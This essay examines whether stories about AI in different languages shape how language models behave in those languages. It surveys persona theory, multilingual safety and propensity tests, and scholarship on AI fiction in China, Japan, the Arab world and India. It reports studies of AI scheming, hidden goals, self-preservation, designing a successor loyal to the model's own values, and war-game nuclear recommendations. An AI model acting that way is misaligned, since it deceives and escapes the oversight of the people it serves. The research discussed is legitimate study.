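# Stories about AI in different languages and how language models behave in those languages

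## The question and the competing explanations

In a war game between two fictional nations, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike less often when its instructions were in Japanese than when they were in English. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave the model the same rules, history and choices in both languages.

A large language model learns to write from a very large body of text, its training corpus. Some of that text is about AI, including novels, film plots, news reports, research papers and arguments over what future machines will do. An AI narrative is any account, fictional or not, of what AI systems are like and how they act, and the robots and computers in it are AI characters. People often say that these narratives vary by culture, with friendly robots in Japan and murderous ones in Hollywood. If so, a model that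 has learned from both might play a different sort of AI depending on the language people use with it.

A model may behave differently in two languages for reasons other than stories about AI. Touchent attributes such a difference to Japan's memory of the atomic bombings, and the explanation does not involve robots.

### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Developers build an AI assistant in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news, computer code and web forums. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful.

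According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a model needs some representation of what each character wants and knows to continue a story in which two colleagues want the same job. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, it needs a representation of Obama. The essay calls these simulated people and characters personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more narrowly as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across all the documents from one speaker. Someone who writes stiffly at work and loosely to friends can still have a single persona, provided their values stay the same.

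A base model can already act as a rough assistant. If its input looks like a dialogue between a user and a character named "Assistant", the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Post-training then improves this assistant and teaches the model what to refuse. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning (in which a second model, trained on people's ratings, scores the replies), and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one of the many personas the base model can simulate, so a person talking to an AI assistant is talking to something like a character in a story.

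AI narratives matter here because the model learns early in post-training that the character is an AI. The training corpus is the natural place to find examples of how an AI behaves, and Marks and colleagues note that the role models there include the Terminator and HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the stock example of a runaway goal in writing about AI takeover. Post-training would not plausibly have rewarded that goal, so the corpus is the likely source. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains. A model might have something like goals of its own outside the character, and stories would then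 explain less of its behaviour.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines a base model's alignment prior as the distribution of good and bad behaviour from which it draws when it plays a given persona. Here, the term means how likely the model is to act well or badly as an AI before any post-training. Tice and colleagues call it "self-fulfilling misalignment" when accounts of badly behaved AI in the training corpus make the finished model behave worse. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher whose work they cite for the idea, called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. However, Tice and colleagues did shift the behaviour of small models by changing what their training corpus contained about AI.

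### Refusals and propensities

Researchers measure safety in two different ways. One is a refusal test, which checks whether a model declines harmful requests from users. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a typical multilingual example, tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The requests concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). Another language model graded the answers, and human annotators checked the grades. The study measured how often the models refused, how often the answer was acceptable, and how often the human and machine graders disagreed.

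A propensity test measures what the model itself does when it has a choice. Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short scenarios from texts on AI safety, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its own successor. It can build a successor that is faithful to the developers' specification, or one that appears faithful to evaluators but is loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned option always offers something that would serve almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, use a looser format. One language model, the auditor, holds a long conversation with the model under test and invents events and tools to draw out bad conduct. A judge model then scores the transcript from one to ten for behaviors such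 as deception and self-preservation. Touchent's war game is also a propensity test.

The difference between refusals and propensities matters for the narrative hypothesis. In a refusal test the wrongdoer is a human, so stories about machines that lie or rebel are only loosely relevant to how the model should handle a request for stolen card numbers. A propensity test often gives an AI the kind of decision that such stories are about. Post-training may also cover the two unequally. Tice and colleagues note that the safety data in their post-training dealt mostly with misuse and toxic language, while their propensity questions were about deception and power-seeking. If commercial post-training has a similar slant, what a model learned about AI characters from the corpus could show more in its propensities than in its refusals.

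Most multilingual tests have still measured refusals. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for reducing safety to whether a model refuses. Even a wide gap in refusals between two languages is therefore weak evidence about AI narratives.

### Four links in a chain

The narrative hypothesis consists of four claims, any one of which can be false while the other three are true. The claims are that text in different languages portrays AI differently, that models learn those portrayals, that prompting a model in a language evokes that language's portrayal, and that the difference shows up in safety test results.

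Differences in how two national literatures portray AI may not carry over to the training corpora. The amount of text matters in training, and a celebrated manga series may contribute fewer words to a corpus than a month of technology news. Much of what people write in Japanese about AI may concern American films and companies. Two cultures with quite distinct traditions of robot stories could therefore produce much the same web text about AI, and two with similar traditions could produce different text.

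Whether portrayals of AI shape a model's behavior is a separate question, since a model can learn the plot of *2001* as a fact about a film without treating HAL as a guide to its own role. The stories that influence a model also don't have to be about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) uses only third-person stories about human characters as training material and examines whether the Assistant takes on traits from the characters it resembles. To the extent that it does, a language's stories about dutiful clerks or cautious doctors, which a corpus search for "robot" would miss, could matter as much as its stories about robots.

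The claim about prompt language is perhaps the least obvious of the four. In *State media control influences large language models*, a study of propaganda, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) state a general version of it, that a model's answers to questions in a language should be more sensitive to the training text in that language. They expect this of Chinese because it shares few tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) with English. But models also show cross-lingual transfer, in which something learned in one language affects behaviour in another. If transfer were complete, Japanese stories about gentle robots would make the model slightly gentler in every language, and a comparison between languages would find no difference even though the stories had affected the model.

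*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracts the pattern of a model's internal activity that corresponds to the Assistant separately in 31 languages, and measures how closely each pattern matches the English one. A mismatch would be consistent with the narrative hypothesis, but equally consistent with the model having seen less text in some languages, so this measurement alone cannot establish the cause.

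The portrayals of AI that a model draws on may depend on the prompt language, in which the user writes, or on the reasoning language, in which the model writes out its deliberation before answering. The two can differ, and many models reason in English about a question asked in Japanese. If the portrayals depend on the reasoning language, an experiment that varies only the prompt language may understate the effect or miss it.

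Finally, a real difference in what the model has learned may not show up in its measured behaviour. Post-training can even it out. A test can also hide it by being so easy or so hard that the model always picks the safe option, or always the unsafe one, in both languages.

### Explanations that need no stories about AI

The most common explanation of a language gap is that post-training covers some languages less than others. Researchers call a language high-resource if a lot of text in it is available for training, as with English or Chinese, and low-resource if there is little, as with Hausa or Javanese. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review of 50 studies, describe how this shortage affects safety. The standard safety methods were developed around English and need large annotated datasets and a steady supply of human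 feedback. Most languages have little "preference data", meaning records of which of two answers native speakers thought better. Truong and colleagues suggest that the same shortage could affect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal while pretending to be aligned. Uneven coverage explains less about differences between, say, English and Japanese, but it may still explain some of them, because a developer may have ample Japanese text for pretraining and still do nearly all of its safety training in English.

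A model may also just be worse at the language. *The Language Barrier* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of failure, harmful answers and answers that have little to do with the request. A model that misreads a question about explosives and gives a muddled reply has neither refused nor helped. Poor language skills can therefore raise or lower a safety score, depending on how the grader treats such replies. To keep misunderstandings from inflating the score, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, use a second model to sort apparently safe replies into real refusals and failures to understand.

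Translation may also explain some of the differences between languages. Most multilingual tests are first written in English, and translation may change the question. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used test set had translated "hot-wire a car" as "warm a car", a harmless request that any model may answer. Errors of tone are harder to catch than errors of meaning, and in a propensity test, tone may largely determine whether a scenario reads as a grave decision or a move in a game. In Touchent's experiment, a Claude model did the translation, and Claude models were among those tested.

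A single failure rate per language mixes all of this together. Zhang and colleagues pull it apart with a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Leaving out the subscripts, their model of the chance of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first inner bracket describes the model under test: θ is its general robustness and δ an adjustment for how it does in the language at hand. The other describes the question. Its difficulty in English is β, the extra difficulty that the language adds for every question is γ, and τ is whatever remains peculiar to that question in that language. The multiplier α reflects how sharply the question separates safer models from less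 safe ones. For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition.

A bad translation should appear in τ, and one developer's limited post-training in δ. The effect of AI narratives has no term of its own. It could appear in δ, in γ if all the models learned from much the same web text, or in τ for questions that involve an AI. The decomposition can therefore rule out some competing explanations, but it cannot confirm the narrative explanation.

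The remaining explanation, and the hardest to rule out, is that a language may bring with it general moral or political habits that have nothing to do with AI. Touchent's appeal to the memory of Hiroshima is an explanation of this type, as is Waight and colleagues' argument that state-run media influence what models write about governments. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, study moral judgments about everyday quarrels, such as one in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. They test all four combinations of English or Chinese for the story and English or Chinese for the reasoning, so they can measure the effect of each language separately. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares ethical dilemmas across six languages and also considers the role of pretraining data. Such studies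 concern judgments of human conduct, so the differences between languages in them can be explained without stories about AI.

| Explanation | Which languages should differ | Where the difference should appear |
|---|---|---|
| AI narratives | Well-resourced languages too, in either direction, in line with how their text portrays AI | Mainly where the model acts as an AI |
| Thin post-training | Safety falls as a language's resources fall | Refusals and propensities alike |
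| Weak command of the language | Errors and irrelevant answers rise as resources fall; measured safety may go either way | Ordinary tasks as well as safety tests |
| Translation | No steady order of languages | Particular questions; it shrinks when a better translation replaces the first |
| General moral or political habits | Well-resourced languages too, in either direction | Just as much where no AI is involved |

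The top and bottom rows differ only in the last column, which suggests an experiment. A model would face the same decision twice in each language, once as an AI system and once as a human adviser. If the gap between Japanese and English is the same size both times, general habits are enough to explain it. If the gap appears only when the adviser is an AI, the result would favor the narrative explanation over its rivals. That result still would not be conclusive, because people who write in different languages may hold different views about how much authority to give a machine, and a model could learn those views from opinion columns and legal commentary without any AI character to imitate.

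## How stories about AI differ between cultures

Most research on how cultures imagine AI comes from scholars of literature, film and science, whose main method is close reading. A critic examines what the machines in a few works want and how people treat them, and relates both to when and where the works were written. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (Nummi, 2022) is a 127-page thesis on two stories, Fei Dao's "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales" and Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy". Close reading can show that an idea of AI exists in a culture and explain how it works in a plot, but it can't show how common the idea is, which probably matters more for a model that learns from the whole corpus.

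A comparison of a few works also depends heavily on which works the critic picks. *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other* (Huang 2024) compares Isaac Asimov's *The Complete Robot* (1982) with *Humanity's Other Shore* (2017), a collection by the Chinese novelist Hao Jingfang. Asimov's robots become more human and more sympathetic to people as they develop. He wrote them to counter what he called the "Frankenstein complex", the expectation that a created being will turn on its creator. Hao's AI systems have no bodies or emotions, and their values and objectives are nonhuman. In this pair the American machines are the friendly ones, which reverses the usual contrast. But the two collections are 35 years apart, and Huang connects Hao's emotionless machines with the rapid progress of real AI, so the difference may reflect the period more than the country.

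Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then both at the University of Cambridge, reviewed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found eight recurring narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, call this the most comprehensive catalogue to date. The table pairs each hope with the corresponding fear.

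| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI gives people longer and better lives | Inhumanity: people leave the body behind and lose their humanity |
| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: people without work lose their sense of purpose |
| Gratification: AI provides friendship or love | Alienation: people withdraw from one another |
| Dominance: AI protects or extends a favoured way of life | Uprising: AI escapes control and sets about destroying humanity |

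Only the uprising narrative is about a machine that disobeys. In most of the others, the machine does more or less what people want, and any harm comes from people getting what they wanted. A culture could therefore produce a lot of anxious writing about AI that gives a language model few examples of an AI defying its makers.

The catalogue's 300 works are mostly Western and in English, so it cannot be used to compare countries. Bode and colleagues describe cross-cultural comparisons as rare. They cite one, by Bareis and Katzenbach, of the national AI strategies of China, France, Germany and the United States. All four governments treated technical advance as inevitable and highly disruptive, though their strategies also reflected political, economic and cultural differences. However, strategy documents contain few AI characters. A count of AI portrayals by country, with works sampled the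 same way in each, would be better evidence than close readings, but this literature does not include one.

### The Global AI Narratives project

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, ran the Global AI Narratives project from 2018 to 2022 to look beyond works in English. The AI company DeepMind and two charitable foundations paid for it. An earlier project on the English-speaking world had found that the dominant stories focused on humanlike robots, represented a narrow range of people and polarised public debate, according to *Global AI Narratives*, a funder's account by the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

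The centre originally planned *Global AI Narratives* as ten workshops of one or two days, each in a different region outside the UK and North America, for science fiction scholars, artists, AI researchers, philosophers, writers and anthropologists. *Imagining a Future with Intelligent Machines* (Dihal, Hollanek and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of workshops as eleven and describes the one held in Cairo in October 2019. Over one day, participants spoke in English or Arabic on four panels, followed by a discussion, and the organisers later added a literature review. This method collects informed opinions about a region's stories, with examples that the participants chose, but it doesn't sample the stories themselves. Since the project also aimed to promote neglected visions of AI, its organisers had some reason to favour what was distinctive about a region's stories over what they shared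 with Hollywood's.

The main work on this subject is Cave and Dihal's book *Imagining AI* (2023). Its 25 chapters are mostly arranged by region: Europe; the Americas and the Pacific; Africa, the Middle East and South Asia; and East Asia. Their subjects range from ancient philosophy to an Italian cyberpunk comic and Singaporean government policy. An opening chapter on the meanings of AI compares the words for intelligent machines in Germanic, Romance and Slavonic languages, Chinese and Japanese. Ho and Hoang (2024) write in *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI* that these words carry different values in different languages. For example, "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour, while a common Chinese word for a computer means "electric brain".

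The book's main contrast is between Hollywood and everyone else. Cave and Dihal hold that Hollywood dominates how people see AI in the English-speaking West "and beyond", and also that visions of AI vary greatly across religious, literary and cinematic traditions. Both may well be true, but the more widespread Hollywood's influence is, the less stories about AI should differ between languages.

Ho and Hoang, reviewers writing from Vietnam, identify no gaps in the book. They worry that Western narratives will spread through the media until other societies' ideas about AI change or disappear. The table of contents suggests some gaps, though. Judging by their titles, the only chapter on Japan is about engineers who build robots with "heart", the only one on South Korea is about policy, and the one on India is about the fiction of Satyajit Ray, the Bengali film director and author. No chapter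 is devoted to popular Indian cinema.

### China: from servants to strategists

The Leverhulme Centre and the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank with a centre at Peking University, streamed a seminar in November 2020 that makes the development of Chinese AI fiction unusually easy to follow. The institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* records talks by two scholars of the genre, Wu Yan and Sanfeng, and a discussion among four novelists.

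Wu began with stories from before the economic reforms of the late 1970s. Their writers hardly distinguished between computers, robots and AI, though some already used the term "artificial intelligence". The machines were obedient servants with an educational purpose. Chinese science fiction revived from 1976, and stories about something close to AI were widely read between 1978 and 1983. Writers moved from robots to algorithms, and then to machines that learn by themselves. As they did so, Wu said, a public that had seen robots as little more than servants began to care about the moral codes that should govern them. Wei Yahua, whose stories soon appeared in translation abroad, was among the writers who took up these moral questions.

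Later generations in the Chinese tradition worried about rebellion and "intentional camouflage", the record's term, which presumably means machines hiding their abilities or aims. Since 1984 AI stories have grown in number and variety, and many recent ones concern competition between humans and the species that come after them. The tradition has changed from within over about forty years, so the older stories are a poor guide to the newer ones.

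Stories about AI servants and AI rebels may also have more in common than they seem to. Xia Jia, one of the novelists at the seminar, discussed Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". Its robots are intelligent but soulless workers who eventually rise against their makers. A review of an earlier collection on AI narratives, published in Reviews in History, quotes Dihal's argument that uprising stories reflect "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools". On this view, a story that begins with an obedient machine often ends in revolt, so a corpus with many robot servants would not necessarily teach a model that AI stays obedient.

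The best-known AI character in recent Chinese film is MOSS, the computer that commands a space station in *The Wandering Earth* (2019). The people of Earth are trying to steer their planet away from a dying sun, and MOSS calculates that the rational course is to abandon them. Unlike Hollywood's rebellious AIs, MOSS maintains that it is carrying out the world government's orders. The novelist Fei Dao used MOSS to make a point close to the narrative hypothesis. He compared humans and AI to parents and children, because an AI takes its principles from the data humans feed it, and asked what would happen if people taught an AI to copy the relationship between humans and machines in this film.

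Other Chinese stories depict a different sort of obedience. Ho and Hoang mention "The Rooster Prince" by Shuang Chimu, which reworks Asimov's three laws of robotics to require robots to observe propriety, the Confucian idea of correct conduct. Asimov's own laws begin by forbidding harm to humans. An AI character guided by propriety might refuse an order because it was unseemly or came from the wrong person, even if nobody would get hurt.

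Much recent Chinese fiction openly follows foreign models. Sanfeng divided science fiction into near, middle and far future and urged writers to concentrate on the emotional and ethical conflicts that AI already causes. The seminar's record strongly emphasizes the influence of *Black Mirror*, the British television series about technology gone wrong, in such stories, and lists examples by Xia Jia, Baoshu, Chen Qiufan and Hao Jingfang. Sanfeng's example of a hopeful future, in which humans and AI work together, was Hiroshi Yamamoto's Japanese novel *The Stories of Ibis*.

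When the organisers asked what distinguishes Chinese science fiction from Western, the novelists were reluctant to name anything. Xia Jia denied that there is any essential Chineseness and attributed the differences to China's particular experience of modernisation. Chen Qiufan said that the genre and its tastes came largely from the West, and that a generation of Chinese authors began by imitating Western ones. He considered it superficial to add Chinese symbols or turns of phrase. Baoshu was readier to see a difference, citing a grand sense of history and themes such as lineage and filial piety, though he thought Chineseness should describe fiction and not constrain it. Drawing on the magazines *Clarkesworld* and *Non-Exist*, Huang similarly argues that the category "Chinese-style science fiction" makes Western work the norm, with Chinese work sold as its exotic opposite.

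Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, argues that parts of Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than their Western counterparts. But Chinese fears about machines are ancient too. Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations* traces Chinese writing about machines to the Warring States period (475–221 BCE), when descriptions of self-driving carriages and mechanical birds that spied on enemies led people to worry about destruction beyond human control.

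### Japan: Astro Boy and his rivals

The idea of the friendly Japanese robot can be traced to popular culture. Hironori Kasahara, a computer scientist at Waseda University, told the project's Tokyo workshop that in Japan robots with AI are friends who live with people and help them, and gave Astro Boy and Doraemon as examples. In Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, a scientist builds a robot boy, Atom, to replace his son, who died in a car accident. Doraemon is a robot cat who comes from the future to help a hapless schoolboy. Takahashi (2019), who organised the workshop, argues that the robot comics and television cartoons of the 1950s and 1960s have greatly influenced robotics in Japan today.

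Dihal and colleagues write that Japanese stories are much less concerned with lost jobs and robot rebellion, and tend to portray intelligent machines as friends, helpers or reliable extensions of humans. They attribute this to a philosophical tradition that stresses the connections between humans, animals and machines. A related and more contested idea, called techno-animism, is that Japanese people see spirit in machines and so feel close to them. White and Katsuno (2022), in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, describe how developers turn assumptions about what emotions are into software and hardware, building in some cultural differences and leaving others out.

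Japanese fiction does include helpful robots, but several famous or commercially prominent works don't fit that pattern. In a long *Astro Boy* episode from the 1960s, a robot known as the Blue Knight leads other robots in revolt against human cruelty, and Atom, the title character, takes their side. In *Ghost in the Shell*, a comic that became an animated film in 1995, a program built for government espionage comes to regard itself as a living being, asks for political asylum and refuses to return to its owners. The 2020 film *AI Collapse* is about a medical AI that begins to sort people by whether they deserve to live.

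The usual comparison between Japanese and American stories also mixes works for different audiences. Atom and Doraemon come from children's comics, whereas *The Terminator* is a violent film for adults. American children's entertainment has plenty of gentle machines too, such as WALL-E and R2-D2. Comparing only children's stories would be fairer and might show a much smaller gap. The results would also depend on what counts as an AI. Dihal and colleagues mention *Grendizer*, a cartoon that became famous on Arab television, as an example of Japanese influence on stories about AI. But Grendizer is a giant fighting machine controlled by a pilot, so a model can learn little from it about how an AI behaves when it has to choose for itself.

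### Arabic, Indian and Soviet machines

Arabic stories about intelligent machines are more than a thousand years old. In one tale from the *1001 Nights*, a brass horseman directs travellers to the City of Brass. Dihal and colleagues connect such marvels with a long practice of building automata. The Banu Musa, three brothers in Baghdad, wrote a book describing how to build nearly a hundred of them. Modern Arabic science fiction dates from the 1950s but has remained a niche, partly because writers felt they had to adopt the forms of high literature to be taken seriously. Its robots are often servants, usually feminised domestic helpers.

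The newer works that Dihal and colleagues describe are often more about politics than machines. In the Egyptian television series *Al Nihaya* ("The End"), set in 2120, the United States has broken up and Arab states have won a war for Jerusalem. Its cyborg hero, Zain, was strongly influenced by *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *Star Wars*. A set of three stories by Arab women features a map that helps women move safely through Palestinian cities, implanted chips that gather refugees' memories so that Syria can be rebuilt, and an Egyptian government database of sexual harassment. In these three stories, people mainly use the technology on or for one another, so a model would learn little from the plots about what an AI might want.

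Many of the region's other stories about AI are imported. Dihal and colleagues report that *The Terminator*, *Star Trek* and *Battlestar Galactica* dominate over underfunded local productions, and that Japanese cartoons are a second strong influence. The Saudi novelist Yasser Bahjatt told the Cairo workshop that the region's cultural contribution on AI was "almost nonexistent". If he is right, much of what people write in Arabic about AI characters is about American and Japanese ones.

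India's popular film industry is large enough to make its own robot films. Their best-known robot is Chitti, the android in the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), which many Indians know as *Robot*. Chitti begins as a gifted helper that takes orders too literally. After a rival scientist gives it a destructive new chip, it builds an army of copies and terrorises a city. Its maker then removes the chip, a court orders its destruction, and Chitti takes itself apart. The film includes a full-scale uprising, as Hollywood's do, but a human causes it by tampering with the robot, and the repaired robot accepts its destruction.

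The title of Anton Pervushin's chapter on the Soviet Union in Cave and Dihal's collection names two main types, the "evil robot" and the "funny robot". Soviet stories did not share a single image of the machine, even though the state controlled publishers.

### What audiences in four countries recognise

The effect of a story depends on who knows it as well as on what its author wrote. Bode and colleagues tested this for weaponised AI, meaning AI that takes part in choosing or attacking targets. They took the four narratives most relevant to war (dominance, uprising, alienation and gratification) from the eight in Cave and Dihal's catalogue and adapted the descriptions to weaponised AI. In December 2022 and January 2023, the polling company YouGov put ten questions to 508 adults in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States. The researchers had also wanted to include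 China and Russia, but YouGov did not obtain legal approval there.

Most respondents in all four countries knew the four narratives. Dominance was the most familiar, followed by alienation and uprising, then gratification. Asked which story had most influenced their thinking, respondents in every country chose dominance more often than any other story. Uprising came second except in Japan, where it had little influence. In Japan, 34% of respondents said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9% in India.

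An open question then asked respondents to consider their own popular media and say what these stories left out. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named particular works, mostly films, and especially *Robot*, its sequel *2.0* and the superhero film *Ra.One*. Some Japanese respondents referred to anime and books in general, and *AI Collapse* was one title mentioned. Only Japanese respondents answered with plain opposition to war. No French respondent named a French story about weaponised AI, although some quoted a saying about science and conscience attributed to the sixteenth-century writer Rabelais.

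Bode and colleagues were surprised to find so little local material, especially from Japan. Respondents in every country readily connected the uprising narrative with *The Terminator* and similar films, but many were less afraid of machines rebelling than of people misusing them, which the researchers call a narrative of malice, or of machines breaking down. The researchers suggest that the Terminator image "might be less influential than widely assumed". In the United States, where *The Terminator* was made, the fear of human malice was especially strong.

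The survey also asked whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating such weapons. In India 57% answered yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while 51% of respondents in Japan were unsure. When asked to explain the influence, 42% in the United States answered "I don't know", as did 50% in India, 58% in France and 76% in Japan.

The survey's design limits what these figures can show about culture. The four descriptions came from English-language works, so the survey was more likely to find Hollywood's themes abroad than other themes, and only the open questions could correct for that. Some descriptions were also very broad. "Dominance" was described as the idea that AI can produce smarter weapons that attack or protect people, which respondents could recognise from news about drones without having seen a film. Indian respondents answered in English,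 so they may have known more American films than Indians who would have needed the questions in Hindi or Tamil. Of the Indian answers to the last question, 15% were invalid, including some that respondents had apparently copied from the internet or generated with AI.

The Japanese results are particularly hard to interpret. Japanese respondents chose "unsure" much more often than the others throughout, with a high of 48% for the gratification narrative. Bode and colleagues cite evidence from polling research that East Asians tend to avoid extreme answers. The low influence of uprising stories in Japan could therefore reflect Japanese fiction or how Japanese people fill in questionnaires. The researchers present their study as interpretive and do not claim that it generalises or shows causes. Still, the study counts against a strong version of the contrast. If Japanese readers had mostly learned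 about AI from robots like Atom, more of them might have mentioned one when asked what the Hollywood themes had left out.

### Famous works, ordinary works and imported works

Dihal has distinguished between "real and apparent differences" in Eastern and Western portrayals of AI, one of the themes of a lecture announced by HIIG (2022), a research institute in Berlin. Critics and journalists tend to remember the works that make a contrast vivid and then cite one another's examples. Dihal and colleagues acknowledge something similar in the West, where a few stories, notably *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, have disproportionately influenced what people think AI is. Asimov's helpful robots and Skynet, the military computer that sends the Terminator, are both American creations, but few people cite the robots as evidence of what Americans believe about machines.

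Variety within a culture is easiest to see in a single franchise. In the first *Terminator* film a machine hunts a woman, and in the second a machine of the same model protects her son and obeys him. Bode and colleagues mention this "Good Terminator" as a sign that films about weaponised AI are more varied than talk of killer robots suggests. Chinese stories, like *Astro Boy*, also include both helpers and rebels, sometimes by the same author. Because stories vary this much within each culture, it is hard to show a difference between cultures without counting. A critic who picks one work from each can reach almost any conclusion.

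The more serious problem for the narrative hypothesis is that stories about AI circulate between cultures. Hollywood films have reached audiences in all four countries that Bode and colleagues surveyed, *Black Mirror* has influenced Chinese novelists, and an Egyptian series borrows from *Blade Runner*. Stories also travel in other directions, as *Grendizer* did to the Arab world. Authors writing in different languages may therefore be responding to many of the same AI characters.

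However, people in different cultures may understand the same characters differently. Bode and colleagues stress that researchers have to examine how audiences understand a story rather than assume that everyone takes the same thing from it. Fei Dao's interest in MOSS was in how machines acquire values, but another viewer might see only a villain, and a third might think that MOSS was right. What people write about an imported film could therefore still differ from place to place.

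### Orders, shutdown and command

The works in each tradition suggest how a reader, or a model that had learned from them, might expect an AI to act in situations common in propensity tests. The expectations in the table are inferred from a few prominent works, which may not be representative of their traditions.

| Tradition | Given an order | Threatened with shutdown | Left in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
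| Hollywood | Obeys until the order conflicts with its mission or survival | HAL kills and Skynet starts a nuclear war, but the Good Terminator asks for its own destruction | Treats people as obstacles |
| China, before the reforms | Obeys, and may also instruct | No clear expectation | Waits for instructions |
| China, recent | Obeys, perhaps while hiding other aims; in Shuang Chimu's story, considers what is proper | May hide or resist | MOSS gives up the people on Earth |
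| Japan, friendly robots | Helps as a friend would | Atom gives its life to save others | Protects people |
| Japan, darker works | May refuse, as the Blue Knight does | The program in *Ghost in the Shell* asks for asylum | The medical AI in *AI Collapse* chooses who lives |
| Arabic | Serves, as a guide or domestic helper | Few local examples; imported films supply most of them | Few local examples |
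| Indian film | Chitti obeys to the letter | The repaired Chitti takes itself apart | Chitti builds an army, after a human has tampered with it |
| Soviet | Depends on whether the robot is evil or funny | The same | The same |

How machines respond to orders hardly distinguishes the traditions, since nearly all of them include a machine that obeys. How machines act when they are in command doesn't distinguish them well either. HAL, MOSS and the medical AI in *AI Collapse* come from three countries, and each sacrifices people to a goal it has calculated or been given. Machines facing shutdown also behave alike in some Japanese and American stories. Atom flies into the sun to save the Earth at the end of his first television series, and in *Terminator 2*, one of the most widely seen films about AI, the machine asks its human friends to lower it into molten steel. Such endings could lead a model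 to treat its own survival as unimportant.

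## What surveys show about attitudes to robots and AI

Surveys in Japan and the United States can help check whether people who grew up with Astro Boy expect machines to be friendlier than people who grew up with the Terminator do. Researchers have run such surveys for about twenty years, at first about robots and more recently about AI. The surveys are only an indirect check on the narrative hypothesis, because they sample people, while a language model learns from text. People who publish a lot about AI are seldom typical of their country, and someone who feels warmly about robots may never write about them.

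### The case for techno-animism

Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("Japanese People and Robots"), traces the idea that Japanese people see spirit in machines to a lecture that the anthropologist Tadao Umesao gave at a design congress in Kyoto in 1973. Umesao said that development was destroying the countryside where Japan's gods had lived, but that the gods were moving into buildings, machines and tools. As evidence, he said that people hung New Year decorations on their cars and set out rice cakes for the telephone and the television. The earliest use Kureha found of the name "techno-animism" for this idea is in a 1983 essay by another anthropologist, Takuji Okuno.

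The religious argument starts from Shinto, which holds that divinity lives in seas, mountains and flowers. *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices. Medieval Christianity, by contrast, ranked everything from rocks up to God and put humans well above objects. On this account, a humanlike machine threatens a Western person's sense of being special but fits easily into a Japanese view of nature. Makoto Nishimura, a pioneer of Japanese robotics, wrote in 1928 that if humans are nature's children, artificial humans are its grandchildren. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) contrasts his remark with an Arab journalist's description of building robots as a "God-crushing act".

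Some Japanese people do treat robots in ways that fit the theory. Owners have held funerals for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. In 2011 the city of Nanto gave Paro, a robot seal, an entry in a family register. A 400-year-old temple in Kyoto has a robot that delivers Buddhist sermons. *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (Gray, 2026), a thesis based on fieldwork in Japan, includes an interview with an elderly man in Tokyo who lives with a LOVOT, a small robot designed for affection. He said he could not imagine life without her. He thought Japanese people might be more ready than others to count such a robot as family, and gave Doraemon as one reason. When Gray asked whether the robot had a heart, he said that he felt one, but that a computer had created it.

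### Spirit without friendship

Kureha's main objection is that techno-animism joins the belief that an object has a soul, a mind or a life with a friendly feeling towards it, though the two need not go together. A person who shouts at a television and hits it is treating it as alive, but not kindly. Kureha also cites research by Nomura and colleagues on children who abused a robot. The children saw it as humanlike and abused it anyway, out of curiosity, for fun or because someone told them to. Another example is the *tsukumogami* of Japanese folklore, household tools that acquire a soul after long use and sometimes curse people.

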